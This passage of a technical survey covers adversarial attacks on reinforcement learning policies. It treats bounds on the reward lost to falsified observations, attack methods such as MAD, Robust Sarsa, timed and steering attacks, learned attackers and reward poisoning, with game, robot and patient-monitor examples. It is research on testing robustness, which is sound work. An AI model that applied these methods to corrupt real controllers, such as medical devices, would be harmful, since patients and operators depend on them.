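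An attacker can in principle handle a victim with limited memory by including the same stretch of history in its own state, though a complete table of the policy's responses to every possible history may be very large. Computation that takes polynomial time in the number of states can also be impractical, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, ten sensors with 100 levels each have $10^{20}$ combinations of readings. The attacker's problem is still easier than the defender's, since McMahan and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard.

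### How much can a small change in the actions cost?

When the exact calculation is too large to run, Zhang and colleagues' bound can still be used. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, it rules out a total loss of reward only if $D$, the shift in action probabilities, is below about 0.005. Either the bound is very loose or tiny shifts in behaviour can eliminate nearly all the reward.

To find out, suppose a policy earns 1 for each hour a patient survives, and a single wrong action is fatal. With true readings the policy never makes a mistake, but with false readings it makes one with probability $D$ each hour. Its return under attack is

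$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1-D)^{t+1} = \frac{1-D}{1-\gamma(1-D)}.$$

With $D = 0.005$ this comes to 66.6. The attack removes a third of the policy's return, even though the policy still acts correctly 99.5 percent of the time.

No attack with the same $D$ can do more damage than the one in the fatal example, in any environment with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacked episode and a normal one run side by side, with their random draws matched so that they agree as often as possible. At each step they diverge with probability at most $D$, and until they do, their rewards are identical. Once they diverge, the most the policy can lose is all further reward, which is what it loses in the fatal example.

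*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proves a simpler bound of $\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the most that the probabilities of actions and next states can shift at each step. For an observation attack, $\kappa$ is at most $D$. The table compares both bounds with the largest possible loss when $\gamma = 0.99$.

| $D$ | Zhang and colleagues' bound | $D/(1-\gamma)^2$ | Largest possible loss |
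|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.005 | 99.0 | 50 | 33.4 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 990 | 500 | 84.0 |

So Zhang and colleagues' constant is about twice as large as it needs to be for very small $D$, and both bounds become useless as $D$ grows. But small shifts can still greatly reduce the reward. For a 5 percent shift with a discount factor of 0.9, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* gives a bound of 5 out of a possible 10 and concludes that such a shift can remove half the total value. The exact limit is 3.45, or about a third.

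Much of the damage comes from repetition. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* bounds the extra safety cost from a single false observation by

$$2L\varepsilon\, C_m\left(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $C_m$ is the largest cost per step and $p_s$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step. $L$ measures how quickly the action probabilities change as the observation changes, so $L\varepsilon$ is a ceiling on $D$. If $L\varepsilon = 0.005$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the largest cost is 1, one false observation can add at most 1 to a total that could reach 100. The formula also links $D$ to the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.05, keeping $D$ below 0.005 requires an $L$ of 0.1 or less, which means a policy whose behaviour changes very gradually.

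The ability to recover from mistakes matters just as much. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) gives a tighter bound,

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,D\,\hat V + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,D\,R_{\max},$$

where $\hat V$ is the gap in value between the policy's best and worst states. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fragile patient is worth 100 when stable and 99.01 when unstable, because recovery usually takes only a step or two. The gap is therefore 0.99, and the constant in front of $D$ falls from 19,802 to about 298. If false readings can raise the chance of a wrong action from 0 to 0.1, the new bound on the loss is 29.8 and the actual worst loss is 18. For the patient who cannot survive a mistake, the same chance of error costs 91.7.

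*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts from an acceptable loss and computes the largest change in observation probabilities that a fixed policy can tolerate before its value falls by more than that amount. Allowing larger changes can only increase the worst loss, so the method can narrow down the threshold by repeatedly testing a point inside the remaining range. Operators can compare this threshold with a sensor's specifications more easily than they could a bound on lost reward.

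### No policy is best from every starting state

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is at least as good as every other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues prove that an SA-MDP may have no **stationary** policy with the highest worst-case value from every starting state. A stationary policy responds only to the current observation and does not change over time.

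Their three-state example shows why. Always staying earns 100 from states 2 and 3 under any attack, so a policy that is best from every state must match that. It therefore has to stay whenever it observes state 2 or 3. It must also earn something from state 1, as the random policy does, so it has to move sometimes when it observes state 1. But the attacker can then show state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3, and the policy will sometimes move when it should have stayed, which lowers its value from those states below 100.

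The problem is specific to false observations. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) considers an adversary that changes the transition probabilities while the policy still observes the true state, and proves that a stationary, deterministic optimal policy exists in that case. That policy can choose the best action for each state separately. Under an observation attack, the policy must use the same response in every true state that the attacker can disguise as state 1.

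*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that such conflicts are rare in practice. It assumes that no permitted false observation changes which action is optimal, and proves that the ordinary optimal policy is then also the best policy under attack. Many small changes to a game frame satisfy this assumption, since the right move stays the same if a few pixels get slightly brighter. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) builds the assumption into the model by limiting the adversary to observations that leave the optimal action unchanged.

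The assumption fails near any threshold. If the best policy gives insulin above a glucose level of 180 and the attacker can shift readings by 5, it fails for true levels between 175 and 185. This may not matter much, because giving insulin and waiting should be about equally good for a patient that close to the threshold. In the three-state example, however, the wrong action always loses a full point of reward.

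A more serious difficulty is that trained networks only approximate the optimal policy. Li, Zhang and colleagues construct an environment in which a network's estimates of $Q$ can be almost perfect on average while nearly every state still has a harmful false observation close to it. If the largest error is small, harmful observations exist near only a small share of states, but standard training mostly reduces average error.

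In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinarily trained policy for a simulated one-legged robot against six attacks. The policy earned a reward of 3,081 without an attack and 79 under the most damaging one. They explain that training stops at policies that no small adjustment can improve, and that such policies can be fragile even if another policy is both optimal and robust.

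### Policies and attackers with memory

Zhang and colleagues suggested that policies with memory might avoid the conflict. A policy that remembers its earlier observations could detect an implausible sequence and stop relying on the monitor. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) use the same three-state example to show that memory doesn't produce a policy that is best from every start.

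Suppose a policy with memory starts in state 1 with no attacker. It keeps observing state 1, and to earn anything it must eventually move, say after the tenth observation. If the same policy is in state 3, an attacker can show it state 1 ten times in a row. The policy has the same history in both cases, so it has the same chance of moving. Moving from state 3 is a mistake, so the policy's value from that state falls below 100.

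The conflict disappears once the probabilities of the starting states are known. If episodes begin in each of the three states equally often, always staying averages 66.7 under attack and choosing at random averages 50. If they all begin in state 1, always staying earns nothing and choosing at random still earns 50. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that for any fixed starting probabilities there is a **Nash equilibrium**, a policy and an attack strategy where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The policies in these equilibria are exactly the ones with the highest guaranteed return.

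Memory can help the attacker as well. In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues solve by hand, the policy first chooses A or B. A leads to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, and B leads to state 1 or 2. Before the policy makes its final choice, the attacker can report a neighbouring state in place of the true one. An attacker that must use the same reporting rule after A and B can reduce the policy's average reward to 0.25, but no lower. If it can remember the first choice, it can use a different rule after each and reduce the average to 0. After A, for instance, it always reports state 3, so the report contains no information. It can't reduce the average further, because the policy can guarantee itself 0 by ignoring the reports and always choosing B at the end, which gains 2 or loses 2 with equal probability. Against an attacker with a single rule, the policy can secure 0.25 by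 choosing A or B at random with equal probability and responding differently to the reports after each. Any single rule that does more harm after A does less after B, so the average stays at 0.25. An attacker that remembers the first choice can do harm after both, so the policy can no longer guarantee 0.25.

In a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway, memory helped the policy more than the attacker. False observations had no effect at first, because the same sequence of moves was optimal whatever the screen showed. Kaplowitz and colleagues then made the game start in one of two states with similar screens, which the attacker could make look alike.

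| Condition | Value in Freeway |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.857 |
| Policy and attacker both have memory | 0.817 |
| Neither has memory (approximate) | 0.759 |

The attack took about 11 percent of the value when neither side had memory and about 5 percent when both did.

To compute these equilibria, Kaplowitz and colleagues split each step of the SA-MDP into an attacker's turn and a policy's turn. An existing algorithm can solve the resulting game, in which the attacker knows the true state and the policy knows only its own actions and observations. The algorithm narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the game's value until it is small enough. Freeway took only two seconds because many of its states were equivalent. On randomly generated games with four actions, a six-step game took 1.5 seconds on average and an eight-step game took 52 seconds, about 35 times as long. A ten-step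 game with 3.1 million states took 2,200 seconds, about 42 times as long again. With one step per reading, a glucose monitor that takes a reading every five minutes would produce a game of 288 steps per day.

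## How do attackers choose which steps to disturb, and how much reward do they remove?

Nobody can compute the worst attack exactly for a policy with thousands of inputs, so attackers approximate it. The simplest methods treat each step separately and only try to change the action. Others estimate how much reward a changed action will remove, or plan a sequence of changes.

Researchers compare attacks mostly on Atari games and on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A robot's policy controls its joints with continuous values and earns reward mainly for moving forward. The policies in this section were not trained to resist attacks, and the attacks are white-box unless noted otherwise.

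### Attacking every step separately

Huang and colleagues' FGSM attack changes every frame to make the policy's preferred move less likely. Lin and colleagues call this the uniform attack. The attacker computes each change independently of the other frames and does not need to know anything about the game's rewards.

That is enough to ruin many game-playing policies. Zhang and colleagues attacked ordinary DQNs with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255 per pixel, or one brightness level in an ordinary image. The score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong, the lowest possible, from 34 to 0 in Freeway, and from about 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. A more sophisticated attack can do little better in these games unless the budget is smaller.

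### The largest change in the action

A robot's policy doesn't choose from a list, so "a different action" could mean a joint command that differs by a hair. The **maximal action difference** (MAD) attack of Zhang and colleagues instead looks for the false observation that moves the action as far as possible:

$$\hat s = \arg\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big).$$

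Here $\mu(s)$ is the centre of the bell curve from which the policy draws its action, and $\Sigma$ describes the curve's width. If the joints vary independently, the attacker divides each joint's shift by its spread, squares the results and adds them up. A hip command that shifts by 0.3 with a spread of 0.1 contributes 9, and a knee command that shifts by 0.2 with a spread of 0.2 contributes 1. The gradient is zero at the true observation, so the search adds random noise to its steps to move away from that point.

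The idea comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose bound on the lost reward rises with the shift in action probabilities. A larger shift allows a larger loss but doesn't guarantee one.

### The action with the lowest value

An attacker can also aim for the action that will cost the most. This requires an estimate of the action-value $Q$, which researchers call a critic. In the **critic attack**, the attacker repeatedly adjusts the observation to reduce

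$$Q\big(s,\ \pi(\hat s)\big),$$

the value of taking, in the true state $s$, the action that the false observation $\hat s$ triggers. An earlier version used $\hat s$ in both places, which measures how good the action would be if the false observation were true. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected form more successful.

The quality of the critic limits how well the attack works. PPO learns only the value $V$ of each state, not $Q$, so attackers of PPO policies have sometimes searched for the observation with the lowest $V(\hat s)$. That observation looks like a bad situation, but it doesn't necessarily trigger a bad action. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, this attack reduced the return only from 4,619.5 to 4,589.3, and random noise did more harm.

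In the **Robust Sarsa** attack, the attacker trains a critic of its own. It records the policy in operation and fits $Q$ by minimising, over the recorded steps,

$$\big[r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]^2+\lambda\max_{\hat a \text{ near } a}\big[Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s,a)\big]^2.$$

The first term makes each estimate match the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. The second term penalises estimates that jump when the action changes slightly, because such jumps send the attacker's search in the wrong direction. Once the critic is trained, the attacker proceeds as in the critic attack.

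### Does the biggest change do the most damage?

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on three PPO policies, averaging the return over 50 episodes. The budgets apply after normalisation, which puts the robot's sensors on a common scale.

| Robot | Budget | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,619.5 | 4,480.0 | 4,469.1 | 913.7 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.075 | 3,167.6 | 2,915.2 | 1,505.2 | 779.4 |
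| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,270.6 | 5,648.3 | 1,140.3 | 1,036.0 |

On Walker2d, the attack designed to change the actions as much as possible removed 3 percent of the return, about as much as random noise. Robust Sarsa removed 80 percent with the same budget. On Hopper, the first attack removed 52 percent and Robust Sarsa removed 75 percent.

Both attacks altered every observation, so the difference lies in which wrong actions they aimed for. A walking robot can apparently tolerate some large errors in its joint commands but fall over from smaller ones. Anyone who tested the Walker2d policy with MAD alone would have concluded that it was nearly immune. The size of a change in output is therefore a poor proxy for lost reward on this task, and a high score under an attack like MAD is weak evidence about the worst case.

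The size of the gap depends on the policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the Walker2d comparison with another PPO policy and the same budget. MAD reduced the reward from 4,472 to 2,869, Robust Sarsa reduced it to 1,336, and random noise reduced it to 3,007. MAD again did little more than noise, but this policy was more sensitive to any disturbance.

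MAD can outperform Robust Sarsa when the budget is larger. Qiaoben and colleagues tripled the Walker2d budget to 0.15, and MAD cut the return to 902 while Robust Sarsa cut it to 1,299. A large enough error in the joint commands may topple the robot regardless of the error's direction. On Hopper, they used a budget of 0.07, and Robust Sarsa left a return of 2,808, barely below the 2,850 under random noise. The 2021 paper reports 794 for the same attack with a budget of 0.075, but that is the lowest return over several settings of the attack. A poorly fitted critic could also explain much of the difference. Robust Sarsa can fail too, so a tester has to tune it.

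The proxy works on Humanoid, where MAD removed 78 percent of the return and Robust Sarsa 80 percent. It also works in many Atari games. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compared two attacks on DQNs in seven games, using very small budgets. The first makes the preferred move less likely, as Huang and colleagues' attack does. The second is guided by value and pushes the policy towards the move with the lowest $Q$. The first, simpler attack left a lower score in six of the seven games. In Pong, for instance, it left a score of −10, while the value-guided attack left 14. The exception was Road Runner, where the simpler attack left 17,012 and the value-guided attack left 5,765.

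A likely reason is that a tiny change can often stop the policy from choosing the best action but cannot always make it choose the worst one. With only a few actions available, most alternatives to the best one considerably reduce the reward anyway.

The reward removed also depends on which change in output the attacker maximises. In Boxing, a version of MAD that shifts all the action probabilities left the agent with 95 of its 96 points, while the attack on the preferred move alone left it with 53. A DQN always takes its top-rated move, so changing the ratings of other moves has no effect unless one of them becomes the top-rated move.

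### Choosing when to attack

An attacker that disturbs every frame is easier to detect, and many of its changes achieve nothing. But there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways to choose which steps to disturb in an episode of 100 steps. Lin and colleagues defined the ideal attack as the one that minimises the expected return while disturbing at most $\Gamma$ steps. They judged this too hard to solve directly and proposed a rule of thumb, the **strategically-timed attack**.

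It scores each step by how strongly the policy prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

$$c(s_t)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s_t)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s_t).$$

The attacker disturbs the step only if $c(s_t)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$. A DQN outputs action-values, so the attacker first converts them to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$. The experiments used a temperature $T$ of 1.

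At the start of the four-hour shift, treating the patient is worth 2.8 and waiting is worth 1.8. Softmax turns these values into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so $c$ is 0.46. If the patient is well in the last hour, waiting is worth 1 and treating 0.8, so $c$ is 0.10. An attacker with a threshold of 0.3 would therefore falsify the first reading, which reduces the total reward by 1.0, and leave the last one alone, where the reduction would have been 0.2.

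Once the attacker has chosen a step, it looks for a small change that makes the policy's lowest-ranked action its highest-ranked. Lin and colleagues tested the attack on MsPacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and ChopperCommand, with policies from DQN and from A3C, a policy-gradient method. They varied $\beta$ to find the lowest attack rate that removed as much reward as disturbing every step, which averaged about 25 percent of the steps over the five games.

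For a DQN, $c$ compares estimates of future reward, but for a policy-gradient network it measures only confidence, which can be high even when the choice of action barely affects reward. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) also timed their attacks by confidence in *Minimalistic Attacks*. They scaled the entropy of the action probabilities to be 0 when one action has probability 1 and 1 when all actions are equally likely, and attacked only frames where it was below a threshold.

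Their attack was black-box, so it could submit frames and read the action probabilities but had no access to the network's internals. It changed very few pixels but could set them to any brightness. To find a pixel to change, it kept a population of ten candidate changes and combined and mutated the best ones, using at most 400 queries per frame. The search stopped as soon as another action became more likely than the original.

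In Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames cut a DQN's score from 224 to 13.7. An unattacked game lasted about 535 frames, so six frames is roughly 1 percent of its length. Disturbing 27 frames also removed much of a PPO policy's score. Games got shorter as attacks became more frequent, because missing the ball loses a life. Much of the lost reward would have come from frames that the policy never reached.

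*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) times attacks by predicted damage instead of confidence. It attacks teams of policies in bursts of several steps, aiming to start each burst where it will reduce the total $Q$ most. Measuring the reduction for every possible start would require playing out each attack, so a planner predicts the reductions over the coming steps and starts attacks most often where the predicted reduction is largest.

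Timing an attack sometimes reduces the damage it does. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four policies on Breakout. With white-box access, a timed attack did less damage than FGSM on all four, leaving a DQN with 58 points compared with 34 under FGSM. In the black-box tests, the timed attack did more damage, leaving 68 points compared with 118 under FGSM. He, Yu and colleagues attribute the weak white-box results to the difficulty of finding the critical frames and setting the threshold.

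### Steering towards a chosen state

Timing alone doesn't tell the attacker where each wrong action leads. In Lin and colleagues' **enchanting attack**, the attacker picks a target state and tries to bring the policy there in $H$ steps. It works as follows:

1. A network trained on recordings of the game predicts the frame that will follow from any sequence of moves.
2. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences of $H$ moves and keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target. It samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats.
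3. It takes the first move of the best sequence and alters the current frame so that the policy chooses that move.
4. It observes the state that results and plans again from there, in case the policy did something else.

Lin and colleagues generated each target by playing random moves from the starting point, so some sequence of moves could reach it. They counted an attack as a success if the final frame was close enough to the target. When the target was fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. These results show that an attacker can control where a policy goes, but the test didn't measure the reward lost.

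### Making a policy serve another reward

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, gave the attacker its own reward. They attacked eight DQNs that played Pong to win. The attacker earned 1 each time the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's end line, whether or not the opponent returned it.

Tretschk and colleagues placed a second network in front of the victim to add a small change to the game frames before the victim sees them. They trained the two networks together as one large DQN, using the usual method with the attacker's reward, but kept all the victim's parameters fixed so that training could alter only the changes to the frames. Once trained, the attacking network produces each change in a single pass and needs no further gradients.

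The budget limited the L2 norm of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared values) to about 2.8 over the 28,224 inputs. Spread evenly, a change at this limit shifts each pixel by about four brightness levels. The changes were visible but would not have hindered a human player.

Over 40,000 frames, the undisturbed victims hit the centre about 100 times, by accident. Under attack, they hit it as often as networks trained from scratch to do so, although the victims had never been trained for that goal and their parameters did not change.

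Tretschk and colleagues also tried a simpler design, in which a separate policy picks each move and FGSM tries to force it. This worked about as well on the five victims they had trained themselves, forcing the chosen move 86 to 95 percent of the time. On three victims trained by OpenAI, it forced the chosen move only 49 to 61 percent of the time, and these victims hit the centre much less often. The learned attack still worked on these three. Training it requires the victim's gradients and the same game, and the attack relies on the owner not updating the victim.

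### Planning for an attack that continues

Robust Sarsa uses the value each action would have if the policy received accurate observations afterwards. This can mislead an attacker that plans to keep falsifying observations. Suppose a robot is walking near a ledge. One false reading would make it stumble and lose 10 units of reward. Another would make it step towards the ledge, which would lose only 2 if later readings were accurate, because the robot would steer back. An attacker using Robust Sarsa would cause the stumble, but one that planned to keep falsifying the readings could walk the robot off the ledge and remove all the remaining reward.

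Qiaoben and colleagues assume the opposite, that the attacked policy will do about as badly as any policy could. Their attack first trains a "deceptive" policy to minimize reward while acting freely in the environment. It then alters each observation with PGD to make the victim's action probabilities resemble the deceptive policy's.

Against DQNs, the two-stage attack from Qiaoben and colleagues cut the score in Qbert from 9,402 to 14 and in Space Invaders from 509 to 0. The best of the other attacks left scores of 158 and 80, respectively. On Walker2d with a budget of 0.15, it reduced the reward to −30, compared with 902 for MAD. The second stage is the weak point because the deceptive policy may rely on actions that no permitted change can make the victim take, and the attack's proven guarantee holds only if the victim imitates that policy closely enough.

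### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Training the attacker in the victim's environment is the most direct way to account for both the budget and the future. When the victim's policy is fixed, finding the worst attacker means solving an ordinary Markov decision process, so any standard training method can be used to search for it. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues used PPO. At each step, the attacker's network takes the true state as input and outputs a change, which the program trims to fit the budget. The victim acts on the altered observation and earns $r$, while the attacker earns $-r$.

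The trained attacker doesn't need the victim's gradients, but it must be able to run the victim many times and observe its rewards. It made two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, move backwards, which pushed their return below zero. Robust Sarsa made them stop moving, which left a small positive return.

Images are difficult for an attack that has to learn a change for every pixel. Sun and colleagues' attack, **PA-AD**, divides the work between a director and an actor. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, decides only how the victim's behaviour should change. The actor then uses gradients to search for a change to the observation that will produce this behaviour.

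Against a DQN, the director picks a move, and the actor searches for the permitted image that raises that move's rating as far as possible above the others. If the victim samples its moves from a probability distribution, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift the probabilities, such as "less left, more right", and the actor shifts them as far as the budget allows. For a robot, the director picks joint commands, and the actor brings the victim's commands as close to them as it can.

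An Atari game has at most 18 moves, so the director's task is far smaller than choosing 28,224 pixel values. Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect director and a perfect actor together produce the strongest possible attack. In practice, both are approximate, and the actor needs white-box access.

In Pong, PA-AD lowered a DQN's score from 21 to −21 while changing each pixel by at most 0.0002. The 2021 attack, given the same amount of training, lowered the score only to 20. In Road Runner, PA-AD cut the score from 46,278 to 0. The Pong limit is about a twentieth of one brightness level, so the change would disappear in an ordinary 8-bit image. The test therefore assumes that the attacker can edit the numbers inside the program.

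On the simulated robots, Sun and colleagues give the same figures as the 2021 paper for the earlier attacks and add their own. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes.

| Robot | Budget | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Trained attacker (2021) | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
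| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The trained attackers removed the most reward on every robot. PA-AD's largest lead was on Ant, which has 111 inputs, compared with 11 or 17 for the other robots. On HalfCheetah, the simpler trained attacker removed more reward than PA-AD.

### Attacks that use the past

The Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), a 2026 attack by He and colleagues, also accounts for what the attacker has already done. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence and learns which earlier entries matter for the next one. AAT takes recent states, actions and perturbations as input, over several time spans from short to long, and produces the next perturbation.

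The attacker first collects episodes in which crude perturbations, such as random noise or FGSM, disturb the policy. From these it estimates the advantage $A$ of each perturbation, meaning how much more it helped the attack than was usual in that situation. Estimates for rare situations can be wildly high, so AAT compresses them:

$$\tilde A=\frac{A}{1+\lambda|A|}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and an advantage of 10 becomes 0.91. This preserves small differences and keeps any estimate from exceeding 1. The transformer learns to generate perturbations that correspond to a given advantage. During the attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it. AAT can therefore combine the best steps from many mediocre attacks.

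The table shows average scores in Breakout over ten runs. In the black-box tests, every attacker worked out its perturbations on a substitute policy.

| Access and policy | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | Best other attack | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, DQN | 355.8 | 34.3 | 46.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| White-box, PPO | 426.6 | 40.6 | 65.7 | 34.3 | 6.9 |
| Black-box, DQN | 355.8 | 118.3 | 98.5 | 40.6 | 28.3 |
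| Black-box, PPO | 426.6 | 130.3 | 99.9 | 48.2 | 20.2 |

With white-box access to the PPO policy, FGSM removes 90 percent of the score and AAT removes 98 percent. The choice of attack matters more without that access, because FGSM then removes 69 percent and AAT removes 95 percent. Overall, He and colleagues report that AAT improves on earlier reward-based attacks by about 3 percent.

They credit the gain partly to the links between successive perturbations. In theory, though, the strongest attack on a fixed policy without memory needs no memory itself. Information about the past therefore cannot lower the minimum reward an attacker can force on such a policy, though it can help an imperfect attacker get closer to that minimum.

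PA-AD does worse than FGSM in both white-box rows, but Sun and colleagues found it the strongest attack on Breakout, where it left the victim with 44 points, compared with 86 for the attack on the preferred move. The two studies used different victims and different kinds of budget. Sun and colleagues limited the largest change to any pixel, while He and colleagues limited the L2 norm. A ranking of attacks from one paper may therefore not hold for another policy or another kind of budget.

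Black-box attackers can now work with less information too. The attacker described by He and colleagues must be able to practise in the undisturbed environment. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker that starts with only recordings of the task done safely, possibly by a different controller. It trains a substitute policy and a model of the safety limits on these recordings, and never queries the victim. During the attack, it still has to read and alter the victim's observation at every step.

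## What changes if the policy is still learning from the corrupted data?

A false reading worsens a trained controller's performance for part of one shift. Once the monitor is accurate again, the controller treats the next patient as well as before, because its parameters have not changed. A controller that is still learning adjusts its parameters using the false reading and any reward computed from it. If it learns that treatment makes patients worse, it will keep withholding treatment after the attack ends and the readings are correct again. Researchers therefore usually corrupt the training data and then measure the return in a clean environment.

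### How large a change makes the worse action look better?

**Reward poisoning** means corrupting the rewards that a policy learns from. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020; a different team from the one that defined the SA-MDP), analyses a learner that receives $r_t + \delta_t$ instead of the true reward $r_t$. The attacker can change each reward by at most $\Delta$, so $|\delta_t| \le \Delta$.

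Suppose a program chooses between two drugs for each new patient, and one patient's outcome has no effect on the next. Drug A has an average reward of 1.0 and drug B has an average of 0.6. If an attacker subtracts 0.2 from every reward for A and adds 0.2 to every reward for B, both drugs appear to average 0.8. If the changes are smaller than 0.2, which is half the gap between the drugs, A still looks better. If they are slightly larger, B looks better and the program settles on it. Each patient who then gets B loses 0.4 of true reward, about twice the change the attacker makes to any single record.

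The attacker could also leave B's rewards alone and cut A's by slightly more than 0.4. Each change is twice as large, but the attacker has to make one only when the program tries A, which happens less and less often.

### Thresholds for a sequence of decisions

When actions have later consequences, small changes to the reward add up. Changing every reward by $\Delta$ can shift an action-value by $\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \dots = \Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that in Q-learning with a table of estimates, one for each state-action pair, the estimates eventually stay within this distance of the correct values, whatever the attacker does.

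Let $g$ be the largest gap in action-value that the attacker has to reverse, comparing the best action in a state with the one the attacker wants there. For an attacker with one target policy, the two main thresholds are

$$\Delta_2 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,g, \qquad \Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,g.$$

No attack can make the learner keep the target policy below $\Delta_2$, but some attack always can above $\Delta_3$. A third threshold, $\Delta_1$, is based on the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state. Below it, the learner ends up with the optimal policy despite the attack. With $\gamma = 0$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ both equal half the gap, as in the two-drug example. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\Delta_3$ is 19 times as large as $\Delta_2$, and the theorems don't determine whether an attack can succeed between the two.

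That range is wide for the fragile patient. With indefinite care and a discount factor of 0.9, treating an unstable patient is worth 9.09 and holding is worth 8.18, so $g$ is 0.91. An attacker who wants the controller never to treat unstable patients cannot succeed if $\Delta$ is below 0.045 and can succeed if it is above 0.86. The problem is small enough to work out the best attack that makes a fixed change to the reward for each state and action. This attack raises the reward for holding when the patient is unstable, lowers every other reward, and works once $\Delta$ exceeds 0.45.

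Zhang, Ma and colleagues found the same looseness in their example, a row of five positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1, so the best policy always moves right. The attacker wants a learner at the left-hand end to keep walking into the wall. $\Delta_2$ is 0.0069 and $\Delta_3$ is 0.132, but attacks with a limit of 0.1 succeeded.

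### Attackers who watch the learner

A **non-adaptive** attacker decides in advance how to change the reward for each state and action, then has to wait for the learner to reach the states that matter. If the learner explores by occasional random moves, this wait may last a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states.

An **adaptive** attacker also reads the learner's current table of estimates. The fast adaptive attack of Zhang, Ma and colleagues uses false rewards to lead the learner to the most distant target state, changes which action it prefers there, and then moves on to the next target without undoing the first change. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states if the attacker can change the rewards by enough and there are few target states. One term in the bound is multiplied by $|A|/\varepsilon$ for each additional target, where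 $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ here is the rate of random moves. With two actions and 10 percent random moves, this factor is 20.

In runs of 100,000 steps on the five-position row, the learner's policy differed from the target for 9,430 steps under a non-adaptive attack and for 30.4 under the adaptive one. The comparison is uneven because the non-adaptive attack was limited to 0.2 and the adaptive one to 1. In a fairer test on rows of 3 to 12 positions, both kinds of attack were limited to 2. The time needed grew roughly exponentially with row length for the best non-adaptive attack and linearly for the adaptive ones. With a limit of 0.1, however, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones.

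### Which problems can an attacker poison cheaply?

A limit on each change is a poor guide to the total change an attacker needs to make. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) ask when that total can grow more slowly than the number of training episodes $T$, so that the average change per episode shrinks towards zero. They call a problem attackable if an attacker can achieve this while making the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes.

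Their attack uses the second method from the drug example, leaving the rewards for the target policy's actions unchanged and making every other action look worse. They assume a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. Such a learner tries the other actions less and less often, so the attacker needs to change rewards less and less often.

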